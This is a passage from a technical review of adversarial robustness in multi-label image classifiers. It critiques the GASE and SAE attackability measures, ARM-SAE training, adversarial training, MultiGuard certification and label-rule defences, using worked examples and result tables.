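The ratio $d_j$ estimates how far the perturbed input is from the boundary of label $j$. GASE uses this estimate instead of running a separate attack for every candidate label, as a plain greedy search would. Selecting 10 labels out of 20 takes 9 attacks with GASE, compared with 164 for the greedy search. Because $d_j$ ignores direction, a nearby label may seem easy to flip even if flipping it would undo an earlier flip.

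In the first worked example, model A has both scores at 1, and the budget is 1.2. GASE picks label 1 and moves the input by 1. If the weight vectors are 20° apart, label 2 is then 0.06 from its boundary, and a perturbation of length 1.02 flips both labels. If they are at right angles, label 2 is still at distance 1, and flipping both takes 1.41. This exceeds the budget, so the search stops, but only after adding label 2 to $S$. As written, the algorithm therefore returns 2 when the right answer is 1. A tester should instead count the wrong decisions at the last perturbation within the budget.

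The formulation also requires the attack in step 3 to keep all labels outside $S$ correct. This doesn't change the true maximum, because an extra flip only helps the attacker. But it can weaken the search, since Mahmood and Elhamifar found that holding some labels fixed often produces gradients that oppose the attack. Dropping the requirement should give a higher and more accurate count.

Yang and colleagues compared GASE with four other searches, using only inputs for which the model had predicted every label correctly. The four were the plain greedy search, one that picked labels at random, one that ranked labels once by how hard each was to flip alone, and one that followed the gradient of the total loss. They tested linear classifiers on Creepware and on Genbase, a set of 662 proteins with 27 labels, and Inception-V3 and ResNet-50 on photographs and satellite images. GASE flipped at least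 as many labels as the plain greedy search, and both flipped clearly more than the other three, especially at small budgets. This is good evidence that greedy selection works better than cruder rules, but it doesn't show that either greedy search gets near the maximum number of flips. Wherever GASE did better, the plain search must have missed some flips despite using more computation.

Yang and colleagues also claim that a randomised greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least a quarter of the best possible value of $|S| - \|r\|_2^2$, the number of labels minus the squared length of the perturbation. The proof assumes that flipping a label adds at least as much squared length when others have already flipped. This assumption fails when labels are aligned, which is the situation that cross-label transfer describes. With model A's labels 20° apart, flipping label 2 alone requires a squared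 length of 1, but flipping it after label 1 adds only 0.03. The objective is also odd, because at the budget of 10 used for VOC, the squared length can reach 100, while there are only 20 labels to gain.

### From the flip condition to SAE

SAE starts from a straight-line approximation. Move the input a distance $c$ in the direction of a unit vector $u$. The score of label $j$ becomes approximately

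$$h_j(x + c\,u) \approx h_j(x) + c\; u\cdot\nabla h_j(x),$$

which reaches the threshold at $c_j = -h_j(x)\,/\,(u\cdot\nabla h_j(x))$. A small $c_j$ means an easy flip, so Yang and colleagues use $1/c_j$ as the label's vulnerability in that direction. They add this up over the labels and count zero for any label that the move pushes away from its boundary:

$$A(u) = \sum_{j=1}^m \max\{0,\ u\cdot a_j\}, \qquad a_j = -\frac{\nabla h_j(x)}{h_j(x)} .$$

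The vector $a_j$ points toward the boundary of label $j$, and its length is one divided by the estimated distance. At the unperturbed input, that is the reciprocal of GASE's $d_j$. SAE is the value of $A$ in the worst direction:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{\|u\|_2=1} A(u) = \max_{b_1,\dots,b_m\in\{0,1\}} \Big\|\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,a_j\Big\|_2 .$$

The second form follows because, for any chosen set of labels, the best direction is along the sum of their vectors. If that direction moved a chosen label away from its boundary, leaving that label out would make the sum longer. Like $C_{W,z}$, SAE is therefore calculated by finding the set of vectors with the longest sum, but it uses input gradients instead of final-layer weights and divides each gradient by its label's score.

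Suppose $a_1$ has length 2 and $a_2$ has length 1, so the boundaries are at distances of 0.5 and 1. If the vectors are orthogonal, SAE is $\sqrt{4+1} \approx 2.24$. If their cosine is 0.8, SAE is $\sqrt{4+1+2\cdot2\cdot1\cdot0.8} \approx 2.86$. If their cosine is −0.8, using both labels gives only 1.34, so the best choice is the first label alone, and SAE is 2.

In the linear case, multiplying a label's weights and bias by ten multiplies its gradient and its score by ten, so $a_j$ stays the same. This is an advantage over $C_{W,z}$, which rises with the length of the weights even when no decision changes. But SAE can still change when the decisions don't. A label with a score of 2 and a gradient of length 1 has an $a_j$ of length 0.5. If the tester uses the sigmoid output minus 0.5 instead, the length is 0.28, and with the raw probability it is 0.12, although all three versions give the same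 decisions. The description of GASE could lead testers to use probabilities, because it calls $h_j$ a probability, yet it sets the threshold to 0, which a probability never crosses. Both methods should use the scores before the sigmoid. SAE also depends on the units of the input, and it doubles when images are rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.

### What a score without a budget can tell

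Yang and colleagues describe $A(u)$ as proportional to the number of labels that the perturbation flips. It isn't, but for a linear classifier SAE does give a ceiling on that number. If a perturbation of length at most ε flips a set $T$ of correct labels, then $a_j\cdot r \ge 1$ for each of them. Adding these up gives

$$|T| \ \le\ r\cdot\sum_{j\in T} a_j\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\phi(x).$$

For model A with a budget of 1.2, the ceiling is 1.70 when the two labels' gradients are at right angles, so at most one label can flip. When the gradients are 20° apart, the ceiling is 2.36, which allows both labels to flip. In both cases, the ceiling gives the correct number of labels that can flip.

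The ceiling can be far too high, because a single label very close to its boundary adds so much to it. Suppose two linear models, P and Q, each have 20 perfectly aligned labels. In P, one boundary is at distance 0.01 and the other 19 are at distance 10. In Q, all 20 are at distance 0.5.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 101.9 | 40 |
| labels flipped, budget 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| labels flipped, budget 1 | 1 | 20 |

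SAE ranks P as more attackable, which is correct for the weaker attacker but badly wrong for the stronger one. Yang and colleagues count independence from the budget among SAE's strengths, since a developer often doesn't know how strong an attacker will be. But when the ranking of two models reverses as the budget grows, no single score per model can rank them correctly for every attacker. A developer who can name a plausible range of budgets would learn more from computing GASE at several points in that range.

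Averaging over a test set makes the problem worse. If a model's scores are spread smoothly across the threshold, the expected value of one over the distance is infinite, so the average depends heavily on the few inputs nearest a boundary, and a median would be steadier.

### The validation has five models per data set

Yang and colleagues trained five versions of a classifier on each of three data sets, increasing the nuclear-norm penalty from one version to the next. They then checked whether SAE ranks the five in the same order as GASE. The GASE budgets were 0.5 for Creepware, 10 for VOC 2012 and 2 for Planet.

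| Data set | Measure | No penalty | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | GASE | 13.5 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Creepware | SAE | 31.5 | 19.16 | 18.06 | 14.55 | 11.22 |
| VOC 2012 | GASE | 10.8 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| VOC 2012 | SAE | 157.6 | 127.3 | 77.6 | 69.1 | 61.0 |
| Planet | GASE | 13.1 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Planet | SAE | 267.1 | 221.5 | 186.3 | 158.2 | 102.0 |

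The order is the same in all three cases. The paper reports a Spearman rank correlation of 1 and a p-value of 0 for each data set, and describes these as computed "on the testing instances". The correlation must come from the five averages in each row, not from individual images. GASE gives each VOC image a whole number from 0 to 20, so most of the roughly 3,425 test images must tie with many others. Their SAE scores would nearly all differ, so a rank correlation of exactly 1 across the images is impossible.

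Five models can be ordered in 120 ways. One ordering matches perfectly and one is its exact reverse, so the two-sided p-value is 2/120 (about 0.017). The reported p-value of 0 probably comes from a large-sample formula, which returns 0 whenever the correlation is exactly 1.

Even 1/60 overstates the evidence, because the five models form a single sequence from no penalty to a strong one rather than a random collection. Any quantity that rises or falls at every step of that sequence would score just as well. Accuracy on clean images is one such quantity. With the same five penalty strengths on VOC, Yang and colleagues had earlier reported clean micro-F1 values of 0.827, 0.826, 0.825, 0.819 and 0.602. These values also have a rank correlation of 1 with GASE, yet nobody would propose clean accuracy as a measure of vulnerability. The last model is also barely usable, with a macro-F1 of 0.143,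 down from 0.736.

The sizes of the changes don't match well either. Over the first four VOC models, SAE falls by 56% and GASE by 21%, but at the last step SAE falls by only 12% and GASE by 42%. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that only the ranking matters, so a developer who sees SAE fall by half can't assume that half as many labels will flip.

The Creepware results can also be checked against the ceiling $\varepsilon\,\phi$, which should apply because that classifier is linear. The ceiling is 0.5 × 19.16, or 9.6 labels, for the second model and 9.0 for the third, but their GASE values are higher, at 11.4 and 10.8. Part of the excess could be mistakes the model made before any attack, probably about one per app, which are included in GASE but not in the ceiling. The extra label that GASE's loop adds could also explain some of it, or the reported SAE values may be too low.

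On VOC the ceiling is useless because 10 × 157.6 allows 1,576 flips, and there are only 20 labels. An image with that SAE has at least one boundary within an estimated distance of 0.13, and the GASE budget is almost 80 times that distance. The comparison therefore uses gradients at the image to predict what happens far outside the region where a linear approximation is reasonable. The rankings still agree, which is mildly encouraging. A more convincing test would compare models that differ in architecture and training method, since Yang and colleagues recommend SAE for choosing between architectures but used only one architecture per data set.

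### Where the greedy search fails

Finding the longest sum is a hard problem, so Yang and colleagues also use a greedy search for SAE. The search starts with the longest of the vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$, then repeatedly adds the remaining vector that makes the sum longest. It stops when any addition would shorten the sum, or when no labels remain. The output is the selected set, and the length of its sum is the score.

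Suppose three labels have the vectors $(3,0)$, $(-2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$. The search takes $(3,0)$ first. Adding either of the others reduces the length to 2.24, so it stops with a score of 3. But the last two vectors sum to $(-4,0)$, which has length 4.

GASE fails in the same way. With a budget of 0.5, moving the input to the left flips labels 2 and 3. GASE starts with label 1, whose boundary is nearest at 0.33, and then finds that flipping a second label as well would take a perturbation of length 0.90. That exceeds the budget, so GASE finds only one flip instead of two.

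The error can be far larger. Suppose an image has only one of 20 strongly correlated labels. Any move that adds the 19 absent labels also makes the model more confident about the one that is present. If the present label's vector is $(-1.1, 0)$ and the other 19 are all $(1,0)$, the search returns 1.1 instead of the true value, 19, because it selects the present label first and every addition then shortens the sum.

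Yang and colleagues justify the greedy search by saying that the objective is submodular. *On Maximization of Weakly Modular Functions* (2018) defines this to mean that the gain from adding an item never grows as the set it joins gets larger. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,5)$ show that the objective, the length of a sum of vectors, isn't submodular. Adding $(0,1)$ to the first vector alone lengthens the sum from 1 to 1.41, a gain of 0.41, but adding it to the first and third together lengthens the sum from 5.10 to 6.08, a gain of 0.98. For the property, Yang and colleagues cite *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016), which covers functions that aren't submodular but for which greedy selection still has a provable bound. That paper defines weak submodularity for functions that never decrease as the set grows, whereas the length of a sum can shrink when a vector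 is added.

Shenmaier (2018) proved a better guarantee in *Approximability of the Problem of Finding a Vector Subset*. A polynomial-time method can always reach $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 80%, of the longest sum, and none can guarantee more unless P = NP. The data sets that Yang and colleagues used don't require approximation. Twenty labels have 1,048,576 subsets, and a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second once it has the inner products between the 20 vectors. For longer lists, one improvement that takes little computation is to restart the greedy search from each label in turn and keep the best result. This finds the right answer in both of the examples here, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general.

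### When the gradients mislead

An exact search doesn't help if the gradients are misleading. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before classification. Very small changes to the image then usually have no effect, so the gradient and SAE are zero almost everywhere, even though a slightly larger perturbation may flip the labels as easily as before. A tester can often recover useful gradients by computing them as if the rounding step were absent.

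Gradients can also make a model look easier to attack than it is. For example, the score $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of 10 at $x=0$, which puts the boundary at an estimated distance of 0.1. But the score never drops below 0.99, so it never reaches the boundary at 0.

An attack that doesn't use gradients can partly check the gradient-based estimates. MLA-CoE, the label-only query attack by Chen and colleagues, isn't blocked by flat gradients. It removes only one chosen label, so it doesn't measure how many labels can flip. If it removes label $j$ with a perturbation shorter than $1/\|a_j\|$, the gradient-based estimate of the distance to that boundary is too large. If it finds nothing shorter, the estimate may still be too large, because the search could have missed a shorter perturbation.

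### Does SAE predict transfer from another model?

As of December 2026, no published work appears to test whether SAE predicts the damage from perturbations crafted on a surrogate. Yang and colleagues compared SAE only with GASE on the same model.

A connection is plausible because SAE includes the victim's gradient sizes and margins, which help determine whether a transferred perturbation flips a label. But SAE omits the angle between the victim's gradients and the surrogate's, as the worked example with models A, B and C shows. All three models have two labels 20° apart with scores of 1, so their SAE is identical. The third column gives $A(u)$ in the direction of the perturbation crafted on model A.

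| Model | SAE | $A(u)$ along model A's perturbation | Labels that this perturbation flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.97 | 1.94 | both |
| B | 1.97 | 1.79 | label 1 |
| C | 1.97 | 0.67 | none |

The directional value ranks the three models correctly, but computing it requires the victim model's gradients. Anyone who has those can also run the perturbed input through the victim and see which labels flip. This is quicker and involves no approximation.

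A low SAE is more informative than a high one. For linear classifiers, the ceiling $\varepsilon\,\phi$ applies to every perturbation within the budget, so an exactly computed SAE of 0.5 with a budget of 1 rules out any flip of a correct label, including flips by transfer. A high SAE means only that some damaging direction may exist, and an attack built on a surrogate may never find it. For deep networks, even a low SAE does not guarantee that correct labels will not flip, because the gradients describe the model only close to the input.

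The six VOC victims in the GAMA experiments would be convenient for a first test of this, since Aich and colleagues have already measured how much perturbations from three surrogates degrade each one. Computing SAE for all six would take 120 gradients per image, one for each of the 20 labels on each model. The test would need clean accuracy and sensitivity to random noise as rival predictors, because VGG16 degraded so much under every attack that it may simply be fragile. Six models are few, but a perfect match in ranking would have a two-sided p-value of 1/360, and a match with one neighbouring pair swapped would have one of about 0.017.

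## Training multi-label models for robustness and testing them

Yang and colleagues use SAE, a score that measures how attackable a model is, as a training penalty to suppress cross-label transfer. Adversarial training and certified defences aim instead to limit the damage from any perturbation within a budget. Cross-model transfer matters when testing a hardened model, because a perturbation from a surrogate can expose a weakness that a direct attack misses.

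### Penalising transfer between labels

The training method of Yang and colleagues, ARM-SAE, minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\ell(h,z_i) + \lambda\,\hat\phi(x_i)\big], \qquad \hat\phi(x) = \max_{S}\ \Big\|\sum_{j\in S} v_j\,y_j\nabla h_j(x)\Big\|_2, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{\max\big(\alpha,\ \exp(y_j h_j(x))\big)},$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, $S$ is any set of labels and $v_j$ is the weight of label $j$. SAE itself divides each label's gradient by its score, so it would explode for a label close to its boundary. ARM-SAE divides by an exponential instead. A label that the model gets right with a score of 2 has a weight of 0.14, a label exactly on its boundary has a weight of 1, and a label that is wrong by 2 has a weight of 7.4. The constant α, set to 0.01, stops any weight from exceeding 100. The penalty therefore falls hardest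 on mistakes and narrow margins. Because it uses input gradients, it acts on every layer of a deep network.

Because of the exponential, a network can lower the penalty by scaling up its scores, without becoming more robust. SAE doesn't have this loophole. A correct label with a score of 1 and a gradient of length 1 contributes 0.37 to the penalty. If training multiplies the final-layer weights by ten, the contribution falls to 0.00045, although every decision and every distance to a boundary stays the same. The same scaling raises the contribution of a label that is wrong by 1 from 2.7 to 1,000. But a deep network that fits its training data makes few mistakes there, so it could lower the penalty partly by inflating its scores.

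Yang and colleagues compared ARM-SAE with penalties on the $L_2$ norm and the nuclear norm of the weights, and with two variants of their own:

- ARM-Primal penalises $C_{W,z}$, so it changes only the final layer and ignores the margins.
- ARM-Single adds up the lengths of the weighted gradients label by label, so the angles between labels make no difference.

Unlike ARM-Single, ARM-SAE penalizes the model more when the gradients are aligned, so separating them lowers the penalty. The table gives micro-F1 and macro-F1 under attack.

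| Data set, budget | No penalty | $L_2$ norm | Nuclear norm | ARM-Single | ARM-Primal | ARM-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware, 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| Creepware, 0.2 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.25 |
| VOC 2012, 0.1 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.38 |
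| VOC 2012, 1 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.23 |
| Planet, 0.1 | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.53 / 0.24 |
| Planet, 1 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.08 |

ARM-SAE has the best score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is macro-F1 on Creepware at the smaller budget, where the nuclear norm and ARM-Primal are ahead by 0.01. ARM-Single achieves about half of ARM-SAE's average improvement in micro-F1, so a good part of the benefit comes from flatter gradients and wider margins, regardless of the angles. None of the models is robust in absolute terms. At the larger budget, even ARM-SAE's micro-F1 is only 0.30 on VOC and 0.13 on Planet.

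### The price on ordinary inputs

Yang and colleagues report only for Creepware how much ARM-SAE reduces performance when there is no attack. They increased λ in steps and measured both F1 scores and the average alignment between the labels' weight vectors, with an attack budget of 0.05.

| λ | 0 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average alignment | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
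| clean micro-F1 / macro-F1 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.46 |
| attacked micro-F1 / macro-F1 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

The alignment average in the table includes each label's alignment with itself, which is always 1. The average between different labels falls from about 0.18 to 0.06, a larger drop than the table shows.

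The strongest penalty raises micro-F1 by 0.19 under attack and lowers it by 0.06 on clean data, which looks like a good tradeoff. It raises macro-F1 by only 0.09 and lowers it by 0.20, so most of the loss must fall on the rare labels. Treating F1 scores as if they averaged exactly gives a rough break-even point: the penalty improves overall micro-F1 if attackers alter more than about 24% of the inputs, and overall macro-F1 if they alter more than about 69%. Few deployed systems face attacks on anything like 69% of their inputs. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds a similar side effect in single-label models, where adversarial training often lowers clean performance and widens the differences in error between classes.

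Yang and colleagues interpret the table as confirming their dilemma that aligned labels improve accuracy but help attackers. The numbers fit that interpretation, but λ changes the gradient lengths and margins as well as the angles, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would change the angles while holding the weight lengths and margins fixed.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

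The description of the experiment leaves unclear whether the attacker crafted new perturbations for each retrained model. If the perturbations came from the original, unhardened model, the results measure how well attacks transfer from that model to the retrained ones, and attacking the retrained models directly could do much more damage.

The linear Creepware classifier has the same gradient at every input, so an attacker can rely on it. The VOC and Planet models are deep networks, and ARM-SAE flattens their gradients at the training images. Flat gradients could mean that the decision boundaries are further away, but the boundaries could also still be close and just harder to find by following the gradient, as happens when colour values are rounded. Inflated scores would also weaken a cross-entropy attack by shrinking its gradient almost to zero. An attack on the raw scores with a margin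 loss, many steps and several random starts would test for both problems. Yang and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat ARM-SAE and no comparison with adversarial training.

The budgets for photographs were also very small. If the images had Inception-V3's usual 299 × 299 pixels, a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 1 on the −1 to 1 scale would change each colour value by an average of about a quarter of a step out of 255, and one of length 0.1 by about a fortieth. Saving the image in an ordinary file would erase such changes if the attacker had spread them evenly. These tests usefully compare the models' sensitivity to very small changes, but they don't show how robust the models are to the 10/255 perturbations in the GAMA experiments.

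GASE is also designed to flip as many labels as possible rather than to minimize the F1 score. Most labels on a typical input are absent, but an attacker targeting F1 would hide the present ones first, since hiding all of them reduces that input's score to zero. The reported scores may therefore be higher than the lowest an attacker could achieve within the same budget.

### Choosing the inner attack in adversarial training

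Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. For several labels, it aims to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} L_T(\theta;\, x+r,\, y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and $T$ is the set of labels that the inner attack tries to flip. With one class per image, the attacker's goal is obvious. With several labels, the developer has to choose $T$, and the model becomes robust mainly to the changes it sees in training.

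The simplest inner attack for adversarial training targets all labels at once with binary cross-entropy. But that loss concentrates on labels the model is already unsure about, so the attack may hardly test a confident label, which an attacker at deployment could still target alone. Drawing a random set of target labels for each batch would spread the training more evenly. Using GASE as the inner attack would match the definition of attackability, but flipping ten labels takes at least ten targeted attacks per image, because GASE adds one label at a time. At ten steps per attack, that requires at least 100 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for the simplest attack.

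In an early multi-label experiment, Rao, Cao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on six of the CheXpert labels (*A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, 2020). After six rounds on clean X-rays, they mixed in images that a ten-step PGD attack had altered by up to 4/255, weighting the loss on clean images by 0.6 and the loss on attacked images by 0.4. The AUC on clean images was 0.876, barely below the 0.878 from ordinary training. The table gives the hardened model's AUC under attack, averaged over the six labels.

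| Attack | Crafted on the hardened model (white-box) | Crafted on an ordinary DenseNet-121 | Crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| PGD with momentum | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.804 |
| PGD with random resizing | 0.808 | 0.846 | 0.836 |
| DAA, which links the gradients of a batch of images | 0.836 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
| one step (FGSM) | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.840 |

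In the same study, an ordinary DenseNet-121 fell to 0.027 under white-box PGD, but that test used a budget of 0.3 per colour value, 19 times the 4/255 used for training. The large gap between the two models' scores is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence works. Averaging AUC over labels also hides how many labels a single perturbation pushes across their thresholds.

Rao and colleagues then combined adversarial training with pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with their neighbours before removing noise. Above a budget of about 0.03, the combination kept a higher AUC than adversarial training alone. But the comparison was uneven, because they attacked the adversarially trained model through its own gradients and the combined defence only with perturbations transferred from an ordinary DenseNet-121. This difference in attacks may explain the combination's higher AUC.

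Developers also use adversarial training for purposes other than security. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) applies FGSM and PGD training to a classifier that assigns verbs to images, to smooth its decision boundaries. Each training image has only one annotated verb, although several may fit. These incomplete labels could make the inner attack harmful. If an image shows someone both running and smiling but the annotation lists only "running", an attack that makes the model predict "smiling" counts as a success, and the training then teaches the model to suppress a correct answer.

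### MultiGuard's guarantee

All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) proves a bound that holds for every perturbation within an $L_2$ budget. It uses randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier's output on one image with its typical output on many noisy copies.

For each copy, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, and the underlying classifier returns its top $k'$ labels. Let $p_i$ be the probability that label $i$ is among them. The smoothed classifier then outputs the $k$ labels with the largest $p_i$. The guarantee has the form

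$$\min_{\|r\|_2\le R}\ |L(x)\cap g_k(x+r)| \ \ge\ e ,$$

where $L(x)$ is the set of true labels, $g_k$ is the smoothed output, and $e$ is the number of true labels that must survive.

The proof relies on the overlap between noisy versions of the original image and noisy versions of the perturbed one. A short perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change any label's probability by much. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then under attack

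$$p_i^{\text{true}} \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - R/\sigma\big), \qquad p_j^{\text{false}} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) + R/\sigma\big).$$

To certify $e$ labels, the method compares the lower limit for the $e$-th strongest true label with the upper limit for the false label ranked $k-e+1$. If the lower limit is higher, at most $k-e$ false labels can outrank that true label, so at least $e$ true labels stay in the output.

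Considering several labels together makes the guarantee stronger. Suppose there are 20 labels, σ and $R$ are both 0.5, $k'$ is 1 and $k$ is 3. Two true labels each have a probability of 0.3, and the other 18 labels share the remaining 0.4 equally. Considered separately, each true label could fall to 0.064 while a false one rose to 0.156, so neither true label is guaranteed to stay in the output. But the attacker has to lower both true labels with the same perturbation. Their combined probability can't fall below 0.228, so at least one of them keeps at least 0.114. By the same reasoning, three false labels can't all exceed 0.103, so at least one true label is certain to stay in the output.

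Jia and colleagues tested the method on 500 images from VOC 2007 with the same settings. Their certified scores are averages that hold even under the worst possible perturbation of length 0.5.

| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| earlier single-label method, applied label by label | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the joint limits | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
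| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

All of MultiGuard's advantage comes from the joint limits, since without them it does slightly worse than the earlier method. Precision is low partly because the smoothed classifier always returns three labels, so a photograph with one true label can't score above 33% even without an attack.

The proof uses only the length of the perturbation, so the guaranteed number of true labels is the same whether an attacker crafts the perturbation on the victim, on a surrogate or through queries. The guarantee therefore covers transfer attacks within the length limit without anyone having to run them. However, it applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it is statistical because Jia and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, with 99.9% confidence that all the estimated limits for that image are right.

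The certified radius is small compared with the perturbations used in most attacks in this field. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 10/255 produces a perturbation of $L_2$ length about 15, or 30 times the radius in the table. More noise extends the guarantee but lowers the scores on clean images. The certificate also doesn't specify which true labels survive, so a tumour label could be lost.

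A list of the top three labels isn't a set of yes-or-no decisions either, so MultiGuard doesn't directly bound attackability. A tester could smooth each label's decision separately. If the underlying model assigns a label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, the limit above keeps that share over one half for every perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $p$ at 0.95, no perturbation shorter than 0.82 can flip the decision. The number of correct decisions without this guarantee is then an upper limit on how many the attacker can flip.

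### Do label relations help or hurt?

Zhuo Yang, the lead author of the ARM-SAE work, gave a talk on his research. Its abstract, KAUST's *To Encourage or to Restrict*, recommends using label dependency for accuracy on clean data and restricting it for robustness. Other researchers have used relations between labels as a defence.

In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) write known relations between labels as logical rules, such as "every cat is an animal", and turn each rule into a penalty. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "animal" 0.2, the penalty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. During training, the penalties push the classifier toward answers that follow the rules, including on unlabeled images. After training, the system rejects any input whose total penalty exceeds a threshold, which they set to reject about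 10% of clean validation images.

One of their data sets, ANIMALS, has 33 labels. Seven are specific animals, and the rest are properties such as "bird" or "carnivore". The table shows accuracy on the seven animals for a partly fine-tuned ResNet-50, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. MKA is their own attack, and its white-box version is also designed to satisfy the rules. The last column shows accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, four of them from AutoAttack.

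| Model | No attack | Transferred MKA | White-box MKA | Worst white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% | 12.9% |
| trained with the rules | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 18.0% |
| ordinary training, with rejection | 92.7% | 88.9% | 39.3% | 36.8% |
| trained with the rules, with rejection | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% | 60.7% |

In the bottom row, accuracy can be higher under the transferred attack than on clean images because a rejected image counts as correct if it was attacked and as wrong if it was not. Even an attack that changed nothing would raise the score. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, uses a stricter definition, under which a robust model must classify the attacked input correctly and not merely detect it. By that definition only the first two rows count, and training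 with the rules adds 25.5 points against the transferred attack but 5.1 against the worst white-box attack. In the other three comparisons that Melacci and colleagues report for this kind of training at its standard strength, on ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, the worst-case gain is between 0.5 and 2.6 points.

Rejecting inputs is useful in itself when a person can review them. But its success depends on the attacker not knowing the rules, as the drop from 98.3% to 60.7% illustrates. Melacci and colleagues expect that attackers often won't know them. That seems optimistic for rules like "every cat is an animal", and *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* showed that an attacker can plan label changes around a public hierarchy. On CIFAR-100, whose rules mostly link each class to its parent category, many attacks changed the class and its parent together,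 and the check missed them. Such paired changes are a form of cross-label transfer that helps the attacker.

The evidence from multitask training also conflicts less with Yang and colleagues' advice than it appears to. Mao and colleagues found that training on several tasks made networks harder to attack, but they varied the number of tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues vary the alignment between a fixed set of labels. In both theories, alignment makes a joint attack easier. Xiong and colleagues write in their survey that splitting a class such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may improve robustness, but this too concerns which labels a model learns rather than how a fixed set is aligned.

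Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from measuring different things. An attack on a model trained with rules may need a larger perturbation to remove "cat", and when it succeeds, it may also remove "animal". Accuracy on "cat" then improves while the number of labels flipped per successful attack rises, so both groups could be right about the same model. The results do conflict with a blanket rule that developers should restrict label dependency, because training with the rules raised accuracy under attack, if only slightly in the worst case, without hurting clean accuracy on ANIMALS. One reason may be that Melacci and colleagues used labels for only 30% of the ANIMALS training images, and 90% of the individual labels on those images were missing. The rules supplied information that a fully labelled data set would already contain.

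Removing every correlation would not end cross-label transfer either. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021), which studies attacks on some classifiers that are meant to leave others unaffected, points out that noise aimed at one concept may also affect the classifiers for unrelated concepts. Settling the practical question would require training models with and without rules on the same fully labelled data and comparing their clean accuracy, per-label accuracy and GASE.

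### What a transfer test can establish

A hardened model that resists transferred attacks may still be easy to attack directly. The best measurements of this gap come from single-label ImageNet classifiers. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attacked adversarially trained models with a budget of 4/255 and counted how often the prediction changed. The transfer-only attacks in this table used ordinary surrogates. Square is a query attack that needs no surrogate.

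| Adversarially trained victim (single-label) | AutoAttack | Strongest transfer-only attack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% |

AutoAttack can change 44% of the ResNet-50's predictions, but a tester who ran only the transfer attacks would report that at least 97% were safe. The transfer attacks also misrank the two smaller models, making the ResNet-18 look slightly safer than the ResNet-50 although it is weaker under both other attacks.

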